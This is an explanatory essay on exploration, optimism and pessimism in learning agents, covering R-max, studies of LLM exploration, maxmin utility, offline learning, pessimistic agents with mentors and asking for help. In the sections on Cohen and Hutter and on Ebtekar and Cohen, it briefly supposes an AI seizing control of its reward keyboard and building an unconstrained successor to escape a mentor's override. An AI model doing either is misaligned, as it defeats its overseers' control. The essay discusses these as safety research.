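In the general reinforcement learning problem, the agent may have to move through other states (here, situations it can be in) to reach an option it hasn't tried. R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, extends optimism to this case. The agent counts how often it has tried each option in each state. Until it has tried an option in a state a set number of times, it assumes that doing so leads to an imaginary state where it receives the maximum reward in every later round. It then works out the best plan under these assumptions and follows it.

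Suppose the maximum payoff is 1, the agent can earn 0.6 a round where it is, and an unexplored room lies four steps away along a corridor with no payoff. Over 20 rounds, staying yields 12. In the agent's model, going yields 0 for four rounds and 1 for the other sixteen, a total of 16, so the agent goes. If the room turns out to be empty, the agent records that after enough trials and makes a new plan.

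If a plan stays within the parts of the problem the agent knows well, it must be close to the best available, because the agent's model is accurate there and overestimates payoffs everywhere else. If the plan leads somewhere little known, the agent learns something, which can happen only a limited number of times. Brafman and Tennenholtz used this argument to prove that, with high probability, the agent earns close to the best achievable payoff after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

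The guarantee assumes a finite list of states that the agent can tell apart, fixed rules for how they follow one another, and a known maximum payoff. The list is the main practical obstacle. Gilboa and Schmeidler's example of a couple choosing a nanny has about a million states. With four options in each state and ten trials of each option, R-max would need some 42 million trials before every option in every state counted as known. The rule also assigns the same high value to all untried options, including dangerous ones such as stepping off a cliff.

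### Whether language models explore

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no explicit default value. A model reads a description of the problem and the results so far, then writes its next choice, so researchers have to infer from many such choices how it treats options it hasn't tried.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models 64 bandit problems, each with ten options and 50 rounds. When the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, the smallest tried four of the ten options on average, and the two larger ones tried 6.5. When they didn't, all three tried only about a quarter of the options. The models hardly tried any new options after the tenth round.

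This happened even when a model had a better method and applied it correctly. When the researchers told the largest model to compute upper confidence bounds (UCB) before choosing, its calculations pointed to the right option 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it chose that option only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it took the best-scoring option among those it had already tried. When the researchers had it try every option once at the start, it performed nearly as well as the UCB algorithm, so it could use information about the options reasonably well but did too little to get it.

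Choi et al. tested GPT-4, GPT-5 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Each model had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two simulated colleagues, who answered correctly 60 and 50 per cent of the time. The prompt included a reminder that a colleague with few attempts might deserve more. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models tended to send nearly every question to the same colleague, who in some runs was the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others. Always choosing the worse colleague loses only about five correct answers over 50 rounds, and the difference in accuracy is hard to detect in so few trials. But Qwen often stayed with one colleague even when that colleague was right 10 per cent of the time and the other was right 50 per cent of the time.

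In a version where the two colleagues had success rates of 60 and 40 per cent, Qwen ended up mostly using the worse one in 50 per cent of runs. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt cut this to 23.3 per cent, and giving the small model the optimistic scores already calculated cut it to zero.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on two options that each gave a reward a quarter of the time, in 200 runs of 100 choices each. With the least random output settings, between 90 and 97 per cent of runs had at least four fifths of the choices going to one option. People in an earlier experiment had divided their choices about evenly on average. Sticking to one of two equal options does not lower the expected reward, so this is evidence of a habit but not of worse performance. When one option gave a reward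 75 per cent of the time and the other 25, the same habit helped the models, and they chose the better option at least 95 per cent of the time. The models could answer only with a single letter, so they could not use the written reasoning that helped Gemma.

### An aspiration level near zero

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) report the closest match to case-based choice. They gave three models a choice among three options that paid either 75, 50 and 25 or −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the options are the same in both versions, so the sign shouldn't matter to an agent that only compares them. The models explored much more when the payoffs were negative. In another test, the researchers forced the first choice and varied its payoff from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The model was much more likely to switch when that payoff was below zero.

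A case-based agent with an aspiration level of zero would behave this way, because it would be satisfied with any positive payoff and try something else after a negative one. The effect was strong in Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, but appeared in only one kind of task in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each setting had only 10 or 20 runs. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models have learned from their training text what size of reward to expect.

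The names of the options also affected regret. With meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Gemini had the same regret as UCB1, 15 per cent of the maximum, and Qwen's was very close. When the worst option was named "Highest", Qwen's regret rose to between 71 and 90 per cent, depending on the task. With accurate names, Qwen's regret was 3 per cent or less, far better than that of UCB1, which can't use names. A model that estimates an untried option's value from its name can skip exploration when the name is a good guide, but has no protection against misleading names.

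### Searching larger spaces

Tests with only two or three options are easy. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses three search tasks in which mediocre solutions are easy to find and good ones take more searching. In one of them, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with several low hills and a single tall, narrow peak. With 48 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.72, 0.63 and 0.78 out of 1 on the three tasks. Programs a few lines long, which explored at random and then favoured or refined what looked good, scored 0.97, 0.96 and 0.84. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, but the smaller GPT-5 mini did worse on all three tasks when it reasoned more.

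Splitting the 48 queries among four separate runs and keeping the best result raised GPT-5's score on the second task from 0.63 to 0.94. Splitting helps a model that settles too early, because it gives the model four chances to settle on something good. It can't help an ideal searcher, which could make all the same queries in one run.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found a similar habit in scientific work. Five leading models, including GPT-5.4, chose batches of experiments from seven collections of known results in fields such as protein engineering and catalysis. Their written reasoning mentioned exploration 92 per cent of the time, but the experiments they chose stayed close to ones already on record. The strength of a model's stated intention to explore did not correlate with how new its choices were. When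 the researchers removed the record of earlier experiments from the prompt, the models explored again. Staying close to known results isn't always worse, since the models still beat the best statistical method on two of the seven collections.

Knowledge from training can also help a model identify promising untried options. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that models help to explore large sets of meaningful options by suggesting good candidates. But every model they tested did worse than a simple linear regression at choosing the best option from data already gathered.

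### Training models to explore

Developers can build optimism into training. Schmied and colleagues trained a Gemma model by reinforcement learning on bandit problems and added a bonus of 1 to the reward whenever the model chose an untried option. The share of options it tried rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and its regret fell. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that agents trained only to complete tasks explore narrowly and repeat themselves. It proposes alternating task practice with runs that reward the agent for discovering what its surroundings contain.

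Exploring less can be better over a short run. The models in *When Greedy Wins* (2025) learned to imitate UCB and often outperformed it, because they sometimes stopped trying an option after a few poor results. UCB's guarantee concerns how regret grows over many rounds, and an agent with 50 rounds and 20 options may do better by giving up on options early. The larger Gemma models had lower regret than UCB in that setting while trying fewer than half of the options.

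## Assuming the worst of untried options

A doctor who assumes the worst of the untried third migraine drug will keep prescribing the first, but she doesn't have to believe that new drugs are usually bad. Economists arrived at the rule of assuming the worst by asking how people bet when they don't know the odds.

### The worst of several priors

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. A person wins $100 for correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain these preferences. If that probability is below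 one half, then the probability of red is above one half, and people should prefer betting on red from urn B to either bet on urn A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the person knows too little about urn B to settle on one prior. Instead, the person considers a whole set C of priors and values each option at the lowest expected utility that any of them gives:

value of option = min over P in C of E_P[u(outcome)]

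Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility, because the agent maximises the minimum expected utility. Suppose the person thinks urn B could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls. If we count utility in dollars, each bet on urn B is worth $30 and each bet on urn A is worth $50.

Under the same rule, the doctor stays with the first drug, which relieves 60 per cent of patients. Suppose the doctor thinks the third drug's success rate could be anything from 40 to 90 per cent. Someone who spread probability evenly over that range would expect 65 per cent and prescribe the third drug. The maxmin doctor values it at the lowest rate in the range, 40 per cent, and so prescribes the first. This doctor has no opinion about which rates are more likely, and so doesn't believe that the third drug is worse on average.

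The argument for the rule rests mainly on two axioms, uncertainty aversion and certainty independence. Uncertainty aversion requires that if a person is indifferent between two options, letting a coin decide between them is at least as good as either. With urn B, a coin toss between black and red gives a chance of exactly one half whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50 although each bet alone is worth $30. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as each of them. Certainty independence requires only that mixing two options with the same sure thing never reverses the preference between them. In their 1989 version, Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person who satisfies these two axioms and some more ordinary ones chooses by the worst prior in some set. Unless the person is indifferent to everything, their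 preferences also determine the set.

The theorem doesn't help the doctor decide where the range should start. If the doctor allows every rate from 0 to 1, every untried drug is worth 0 and ranks below any drug that has ever helped anyone. A maxmin agent still has to choose a set of priors, just as a Bayesian has to choose a single prior.

### Pessimism about change

Maxmin counts uncertainty against an option whether or not the option is new. If the doctor's usual drug has a confusing record and another hospital has measured a new drug precisely, a maxmin doctor may well switch. Cao, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Fear of the Unknown*, wanted a model in which people fear the unfamiliar in particular. Their agent has a status quo s, and prefers another option x only if

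min over P in C of { E_P[U(x)] − E_P[U(s)] } > 0

To replace the status quo, x must be better under every prior the agent considers. Suppose two drugs could each have any success rate from 0.4 to 0.8, independently of each other. A maxmin doctor values both at 0.4 and is indifferent between them. Under the rule of Cao and colleagues, a doctor who already prescribes the first drug keeps it, because switching could lower the success rate from 0.8 to 0.4. A colleague who already prescribes the second drug keeps it for the same reason. The two doctors choose differently even though they have identical beliefs and neither thinks their own drug is better.

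Cao and colleagues apply this to investors. Someone thinking of buying a share worries that it is worth less than the data suggest, while someone thinking of selling the same share worries that it is worth more. The lowest price at which a person would sell is therefore higher than the highest price at which that person would buy, by

gap = 2κσ/√T

where σ is the standard deviation of the share's payoff, T is the number of past observations, and κ measures how uncertain the investor is about the average. With σ at 0.5, T at 100 and κ at 1, the gap is 0.1. At prices inside the gap the investor does nothing, much as if every trade carried a fee of 5 per cent. With κ at 2, the investor allows for an error in the average of at most a fifth of a standard deviation. That is already enough for someone who holds four of 500 equally promising shares to see no point in buying a fifth.

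Requiring x to win under every prior is extreme, but Cao and colleagues get similar results when x only has to win under a large enough share of priors.

The two models make different predictions when the ambiguous option is the one a person already has. A maxmin agent would swap it for an unambiguous one of similar quality, while an agent who fears change would keep it. *Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias* reports three experiments in which people preferred to keep an ambiguous option they owned when offered an unambiguous one in exchange. Maxmin alone can't explain this result, which fits the model of Cao and colleagues but would also fit a simple dislike of swapping.

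### Learning from records that cannot grow

Pessimism has a different justification when an agent must choose from data that someone else has collected and cannot test anything first. Machine learning researchers call this offline or batch learning. If the records cover many options, some with only a few results, one of the rarely tried options may well have the best average through luck alone. The pessimistic remedy is to score each option by a lower confidence bound, roughly the lowest mean payoff that the evidence leaves plausible, and to choose the highest score. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put this rule and its rivals into one formula:

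score = average payoff + α/√n

Here n is the number of results for the option. The rule is optimistic when α is positive and pessimistic when α is negative. When α is zero, the agent chooses the option with the best average result. The table applies the formula to the doctor's records and one added case, in which a colleague gave the third drug to a patient who got better.

| Rule | First drug (12 of 20) | Second drug (8 of 20) | Third drug (1 of 1) | Choice |
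|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, α = 1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 2.00 | Third |
| Neutral, α = 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Third |
| Pessimistic, α = −1 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.00 | First |

If nobody had tried the third drug, n would be zero and the adjustment would be infinite. The optimist would have to choose the drug, the pessimist could never choose it, and the neutral rule would have no average to use.

The pessimistic rule is appealing because it limits how much the agent can lose. Assume that each option's true mean lies within some margin of its average, with a wider margin for options that have fewer results. The agent picks the option with the highest lower bound (its average minus its margin). That option's true mean is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. The best option's lower bound is at most two margins below its true mean, so the agent loses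 at most twice the best option's margin, however bad the data on the others may be. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the general lesson that a pessimist's loss comes only from underestimating the best policy. If nobody has tried the best option, however, its margin is enormous and the guarantee is worthless.

Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism has no advantage in the worst case. Over a wide range of α, whether positive, negative or zero, the largest possible regret is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest that any rule could achieve. This is because the worst case depends on the option with the fewest results, and an optimist does badly if that option is poor, while a pessimist does badly if it is excellent.

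The rules perform very differently on particular problems. Pessimism does well if the records contain many trials of at least one good option. Optimism does well if they contain many trials of every option worse than some good one, which is a harder condition to meet. Suppose that five of ten options, picked at random, have very long records and the other five have one result each. Then, with probability at least 251/252, Xiao and colleagues' bound on regret is lower for the pessimist than for the optimist. With two options, one of them well tested, the corresponding figure is one half. Pessimism also did better on most problems in their simulations with larger numbers of options.

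Xiao and colleagues also proved that for any rule, there is some problem on which it loses arbitrarily many times more than a rule suited to that problem. To justify pessimism, they had to change the standard and compare regret with the difficulty of estimating how good the best option is. By that standard, the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal and the other two are not. A critic might object that they chose the standard to favour pessimism, but they claim only to have characterised when pessimism helps, which is when the records are informative about the best option.

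Later work suggests that condition is fairly realistic. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) summarise results by Rashidinejad and colleagues, who proved that the pessimistic rule can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, and that it adapts to how close the data are to an expert's choices. Hospital records come from doctors who mostly prescribed what they thought would work, so the records probably contain many trials of at least one decent drug.

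Sentenac and colleagues study an agent that starts with old records and then learns from its own choices. If one drug is untested and only one patient is left to treat, the optimistic rule gives that patient the untested drug, even if several other drugs have good records. Over many patients, though, exploration leads to better treatment, and the pessimistic rule falls behind. They designed a rule that begins pessimistically and becomes more optimistic, and proved that at any point it does nearly as well as the better of the two. Such a rule would suit a doctor who doesn't know whether 12 or 200 patients are still to come.

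Bayesians have challenged pessimism even for fixed records. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) proposes minimising regret directly instead of maximising a lower bound, and reports tighter guarantees and better results than earlier Bayesian methods, most of which were pessimistic. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two options, one of which never appears in the records. The other pays 1 with probability one half. The pessimistic agent trains several models of the payoffs and subtracts a penalty wherever the models disagree. They disagree about ten times more on the untried option, so with a large enough penalty the agent never chooses it. The Bayesian agent averages over the models, tries the new option for a few of its 100 rounds, and keeps it if it turns out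 better, so it loses a little when the new option is worse and gains a lot when it is better.

On 33 standard datasets, Ni and colleagues' full method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods. It achieved the best results to date on seven and did particularly well where the data came from poor policies. This is good evidence against automatic pessimism, but their agent could keep learning after the recorded data ended, and in the two-option example a bad choice lost at most one round's payoff.

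### Planning for the worst of the likely worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, considered a more dangerous setting, where an agent might do something disastrous that its designers never thought of. In a complicated world, designers can't list every bad outcome and program the agent to avoid them all, so Cohen and Hutter looked for an agent that avoids new kinds of failure without a list.

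The agent is an idealised Bayesian with a countable set of world-models, each of which assigns probabilities to the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. It also has a mentor, which could be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

1. It ranks the world-models by their current probability and takes them from the top until together they cover more than a share β of its belief. With β at 0.95, Cohen and Hutter call the agent 95 per cent pessimistic.
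2. For each possible plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models gives. It prefers the plan for which this lowest figure is highest, and the figure for that plan is its pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and works out what that mentor would earn in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the pessimistic value is zero.

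Suppose there are four world-models with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. A familiar plan has a value of 0.6 in all of them. A new plan has a value of 1 in every model except the third, where its value is 0, so its ordinary expected value is 0.93. With β at 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and prefers the new plan, since its value is 1 in both. With β at 0.95, the agent also considers the third model. The new plan's lowest value is then 0, so the agent prefers the familiar one. The agent gives the third model as much weight as the first, despite its much lower probability, and ignores the fourth.

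The main safety result is what Cohen and Hutter call the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Take any event E that a program could recognise, within set limits on time and memory, from the record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one that makes E happen for the first time. Either the mentor does it, or it never happens. More exactly,

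P(the agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the probability the agent gave the true world at the start, and c is the ratio between the starting probability of a certain altered copy of that world and w.

The proof depends on the altered copy, which behaves exactly like the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, every observation fits the copy and the original equally well, so the ratio between their probabilities stays at c. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would cause E at the next step then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either finds a better plan or, if there is none, lets the mentor choose.

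Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior made an agent imagine ruin after any departure from one policy, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent imagines ruin after unprecedented events in general. But a mentor can still show Cohen and Hutter's agent that some of these events are harmless.

The theorem can require extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that w is less of a problem than it looks, since the mentor could make all the choices for a while and the agent could start from the beliefs it had formed by then. Even if this raised w to 0.5, β would still have to be at least 0.999995, because the mentor's choices would not raise c.

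Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite this caution, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor in the long run, and that the probability of it handing a choice to the mentor falls towards zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an option with a reward of 1 and an option with a reward of 1/2, and the agent ends up choosing the better one more than half the time. Similarly, if a specialist prescribed the two old migraine drugs at random, the agent would learn to favour the better one. But if no specialist would ever prescribe the third drug, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would almost certainly never prescribe it either.

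Whether the agent could greatly outperform a capable human is an open question. Cohen and Hutter argue only informally that it could, because people often miss patterns that their own evidence makes 99 per cent certain, and a 99 per cent pessimistic agent should be able to use these. They also suggest that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward, though they acknowledge that their argument doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the agent can't tell whether its reward is the number an operator types or the operator's actual satisfaction. Taking over the keyboard would earn high reward in the first case and low reward in the second, so a pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously would leave the keyboard alone.

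### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from an agent that maximises expected reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent thinks it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It is like an employee in "golden handcuffs", whose pay is too good to risk by changing jobs.

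Suppose a familiar plan always pays 0.9. A new plan pays 1 with probability 0.98 and −L otherwise, so it is worth

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × L

With L at 0, the new plan is worth 0.98 and the agent takes it. With L at 4, the two plans are worth the same, and above 4 the agent refuses the new one. The agent's estimate of the chance of trouble stays at 2 per cent throughout, so its choice changes only because the imagined loss is larger.

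A case-based agent with a low aspiration level would also stay with the familiar plan, but its caution would be cruder, because it gives every untried option the same value. With L at 10, Ebtekar and Cohen's agent refuses a new plan that has a 2 per cent chance of disaster, which is worth 0.78, but accepts one with a 0.1 per cent chance, which is worth about 0.99. If every familiar option falls short of a case-based agent's aspiration level, it turns to something untried, which is when Ebtekar and Cohen would want it to get help.

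Whenever the predicted value of their agent's best plan is −1 or less, a mentor overrides the agent and chooses its next action. In the example, if only the new plan were available, the mentor would take over once L reached 99.

Mentors also take over at random times, so that the agent can learn from what they do. At step t, if the agent is in charge, a mentor takes over with probability 1/∛t and stays in charge for a period that grows slowly with t. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of time the mentors spend in charge shrinks to zero, but this can take a very long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still choose about 70 per cent of actions around the millionth step, and about 4 per cent around the trillionth. Ebtekar and Cohen use this schedule to prove a theorem, and a practical version would surely need a different one.

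The theorem bounds the agent's regret against the best mentor. Over the first T steps, the number of steps at which the agent's prospects are clearly worse than the best mentor's grows hardly faster than T^(2/3). For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1 per cent, though the full bound also contains large constants. Some of these grow with the square of L or faster, so a more cautious agent has a weaker guarantee. Cohen and Hutter had proved only that their agent eventually catches up with a single mentor, without showing how fast.

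### When a moment counts as new

Goodman objected that any two things are alike in some respect. One could also object that every moment is new in some respect, since nobody has treated this patient at this minute on this date. An agent that avoided everything new in that sense could do nothing. Ebtekar and Cohen address this with a measure called stopping complexity, which Vovk and Pavlovic introduced in 2017. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment. The shorter the program, the more novel the moment.

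The first time anyone gives a child the drug is a novel moment, because "halt when a patient under 12 gets the drug" is a short program. An ordinary Tuesday prescription for the 21st adult is much less novel, since a program would need many details to single it out. Oddly, the millionth step also counts as fairly novel by this measure, even if nothing unusual happens, because "halt at step 1,000,000" is short too.

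The agent has the same kind of prior as AIXI, which favours worlds with short programs. Among them are worlds that behave as the agent has always observed until some short test comes out positive, and then pay −L forever. At a novel moment such a test has just come out positive, and past experience can't rule these worlds out. If the agent gives them a total probability of p, no plan can be worth more than

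(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L)

This falls to −1 when p reaches 2/(L + 1), and the override transfers control to a mentor. If L is 999, a p of 1 in 500 is enough to trigger the override.

It follows that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, the agent will never be the first to cause an event that a program of K bits can recognise. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's result, this one doesn't depend on how complicated the true world is, and it holds with certainty instead of high probability. The agent also needs more than one precedent before it treats an event as normal. For example, if L is 100 times larger than the theorem requires for some event, Ebtekar and Cohen's formula implies that mentors would have to cause the event about nine times before the agent could.

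The constant C is a weak point. It depends on the choice of programming language, which already caused trouble for AIXI. Without a value for C, nobody can calculate how large L should be for a given harm.

### Caution that a network learned

Researchers have also built and run pessimistic agents. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained one on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The agent had eleven options. Ten named a digit and gave a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The eleventh, which we can think of as asking for help, always gave 0.25. The researchers then showed the agent pictures of clothes and letters. In the terms used earlier, the agent had familiar options in a new problem.

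An ordinary network, trained to predict each option's payoff, asked for help with fewer than 2 per cent of the clothing pictures and named a digit for nearly all the rest. To make a cautious agent, the researchers trained 2,000 networks on the same digits from different random starting points, then improved the agent's policy in 100 rounds. In each round they drew a sample of 20 networks, found the one that predicted the lowest payoff for the current policy, and adjusted the policy to raise the payoff that network predicted. The networks all predict that asking for help pays 0.25, but their predictions differ for labelling a picture of a boot "five", so the agent learns to ask for help without being told which option is safe.

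When the researchers prepared a separate policy for each picture, the most cautious agent asked for help with 89 per cent of the clothes and 68 per cent of the letters, which were 46 and 69 times the ordinary network's rates. Most of the letters it didn't ask about look like digits, such as o, s and l. It asked for help with only 2 per cent of real digits, and all the agents named at least 96 per cent of those correctly. When one policy had to cover all the pictures, the most cautious agent asked for help with only 29 per cent of the clothes and 6 per cent of the letters, probably because a network that makes pessimistic predictions for one picture may make optimistic ones for the next.

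In a harder version, the cautious choice was less obvious. Naming a higher digit earned a larger reward if it was right and a larger penalty if it was wrong, so low digits were the safer guesses. The cautious agents moved towards low digits when they saw clothes. In another version, a signal in the picture showed whether help was available, and agents were penalised for asking when it was not. They learned to ask only when help was available.

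The agent's caution depended on the amount of training, which the theorems don't show. With 1 per cent of the digit images and slightly noisy payoffs, the pessimistic method produced no caution. An agent has to know its familiar options well before it can fall back on them, and the networks hadn't yet learned that asking for help has a reliable payoff. With 10 per cent, the agent was even more cautious than with the full set.

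The last test was a simple driving game. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road. When the researchers then put obstacles on the road, ordinary agents drove at full speed nearly all the time. The cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues call their method a proof of concept. It covers uncertainty about payoffs but assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the situation, and someone driving on snow for the first time does not know this. It also requires calculating exactly how each policy performs, so it works only in small problems.

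### Where the guarantees stop

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's models. They argue that the agent can consider every world a computer could simulate, a set so large that the assumption becomes harmless. But nobody can build such an agent, and a smaller set could easily omit the true world. The safety proof also depends on the altered copies, in which reward stops after the event. A designer who left those out to save computing time would lose the guarantee, even if the true world were included.

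Neither ideal agent would run in practice. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is not computable. Cohen and Hutter describe a way to protect against events that a program can recognise quickly, but the resulting procedure is still very slow. Both pairs of researchers hope that approximations will keep the useful properties. Ebtekar and Cohen point to recent work suggesting that neural networks learn well because they, too, are biased towards simple explanations. If so, developers might be able to train a network to be pessimistic in the right way. The digit experiments give this some support, on a very small scale.

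Harms that are hard to describe remain a problem even for the ideal agents. Cohen and Hutter rightly emphasise that the theorem applies even if the designers don't know the description of a harm. But a short description has to exist, and it has to identify the harm from the agent's own record of what it did and observed. A power failure at a hospital may have such a description, but a gradual loss of patients' trust in their doctors probably doesn't. Every extra bit in the description doubles the L that Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem requires, so a harm that takes 30 more bits to describe needs an L about a billion times as large. Raising L that far would make the agent call for a mentor far more often.

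This pessimism also stops the agent from doing harmless things that have never been done. Curing a disease for the first time is as unprecedented as causing an epidemic, and may be as easy to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that their agent can't achieve anything that is beyond all its mentors. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that these are safe. This moves the difficulty to the mentors, and the same difficulty arises in proofs about when an agent should ask for help. Being limited to what mentors can achieve may be no great loss for the third migraine drug, since a specialist could try it first, but it is a serious loss if the agent was built to find treatments that no specialist would think of.

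Even a trustworthy mentor might take over too late. Ebtekar and Cohen worry that their agent could build a successor without its constraints, which would keep running after the mentor had taken control of the original. The theorem rules this out only if the act of building one has a short enough description.

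## Asking a mentor or keeping to known behaviour

A doctor who has never prescribed the third migraine drug can ask a specialist who has used it for years. Fixed defaults, priors, optimism and pessimism all assign a value to the drug despite the doctor's ignorance. The doctor doesn't need that value if a competent specialist can say what they would prescribe for this patient, because the doctor can then prescribe the same. Asking takes a few minutes, while trying the wrong drug could kill the patient. The specialist's answer also draws on evidence that the doctor's own records don't contain. If no specialist is available, the doctor can still stay close to what specialists usually prescribe.

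### Getting through every round

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how rarely an agent can ask and still stay safe. In each round the agent sees a new situation, such as a patient, and either picks an option or asks a mentor, whose choice it then carries out. The payoff μ is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all T rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs:

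P(no catastrophe) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

If every payoff is 0.999, the agent has a 0.37 probability of getting through 1,000 rounds. In an ordinary bandit problem, where payoffs add up, the same shortfall would lower its total from 1,000 to 999.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

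To ask less often over time, the agent has to apply one answer to many patients. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", which limits the loss from using the mentor's choice for one situation x′ in another situation x:

|μ(x, mentor's choice for x) − μ(x, mentor's choice for x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

An agent that has asked a mentor can carry over the mentor's choice to similar problems. The case-based rule also relies on resemblance between problems, but it carries over past payoffs instead.

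### When a few questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with local generalisation, no method works for every mentor. If an agent asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds, there are problems in which the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two options. The range consists of many equal sections. In each section, one option is safe throughout, and we can imagine a coin toss decided which. The other option is slightly risky in the middle of the section and safe at the edges. The risk therefore changes gradually, as local generalisation requires, but the agent learns nothing about the next section from a mentor's answer in this one.

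Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. Each wrong choice then carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent asks no questions in at least nine tenths of the sections and will guess wrong in about half of those, making about 450,000 wrong choices. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With a million sections, L would limit the risk from each mistake so tightly that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with probability about 0.78.

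Few real specialists switch back and forth like this. A specialist might instead give a drug to every patient whose blood pressure is below some cut-off and to nobody above it, and an agent could locate that cut-off quite precisely from a modest number of answers. The positive result covers mentors like this, whose policies belong to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes.

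The VC dimension of a class is one measure of how hard the class is to learn. It is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of choices between two options. It is 1 for a single cut-off, but in the construction with sections it grows without limit as the number of rounds increases. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't cluster too tightly, the agent can get both its total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help as close to zero as it likes, given enough rounds. Plaut and colleagues prove the same result for situations chosen by an adversary, under a stricter condition on the class.

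In this method, the agent gives weights to candidate policies and shifts weight away from those that disagree with the mentor's answers, which makes mistakes rare. It also asks whenever a situation is far from the relevant situations it has already asked about, which limits the harm from each remaining mistake. Both parts are necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid mistakes entirely, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent could do that while rarely asking.

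### Asking when no past answer is close

An agent could avoid every catastrophe and still perform its task badly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore extended the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments that their choices can change permanently. The agent and the mentor start from the same place and then follow separate paths, and regret is the difference between their total rewards. Without help, no agent could guarantee low regret, because an untried option may lead to permanent ruin or be the only way to avoid it.

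The agent first works out what it would do by default. It then checks whether the mentor, when asked, has ever chosen that option in a situation within a distance ε of the current one. If so, the agent takes that option. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

Suppose a program describes migraine patients only by age, and ε is 3 years. A specialist has recommended a full dose of the first drug at ages 30 and 45, and a half dose at 70.

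| New patient's age | Program's default | Nearest answer recommending that dose | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
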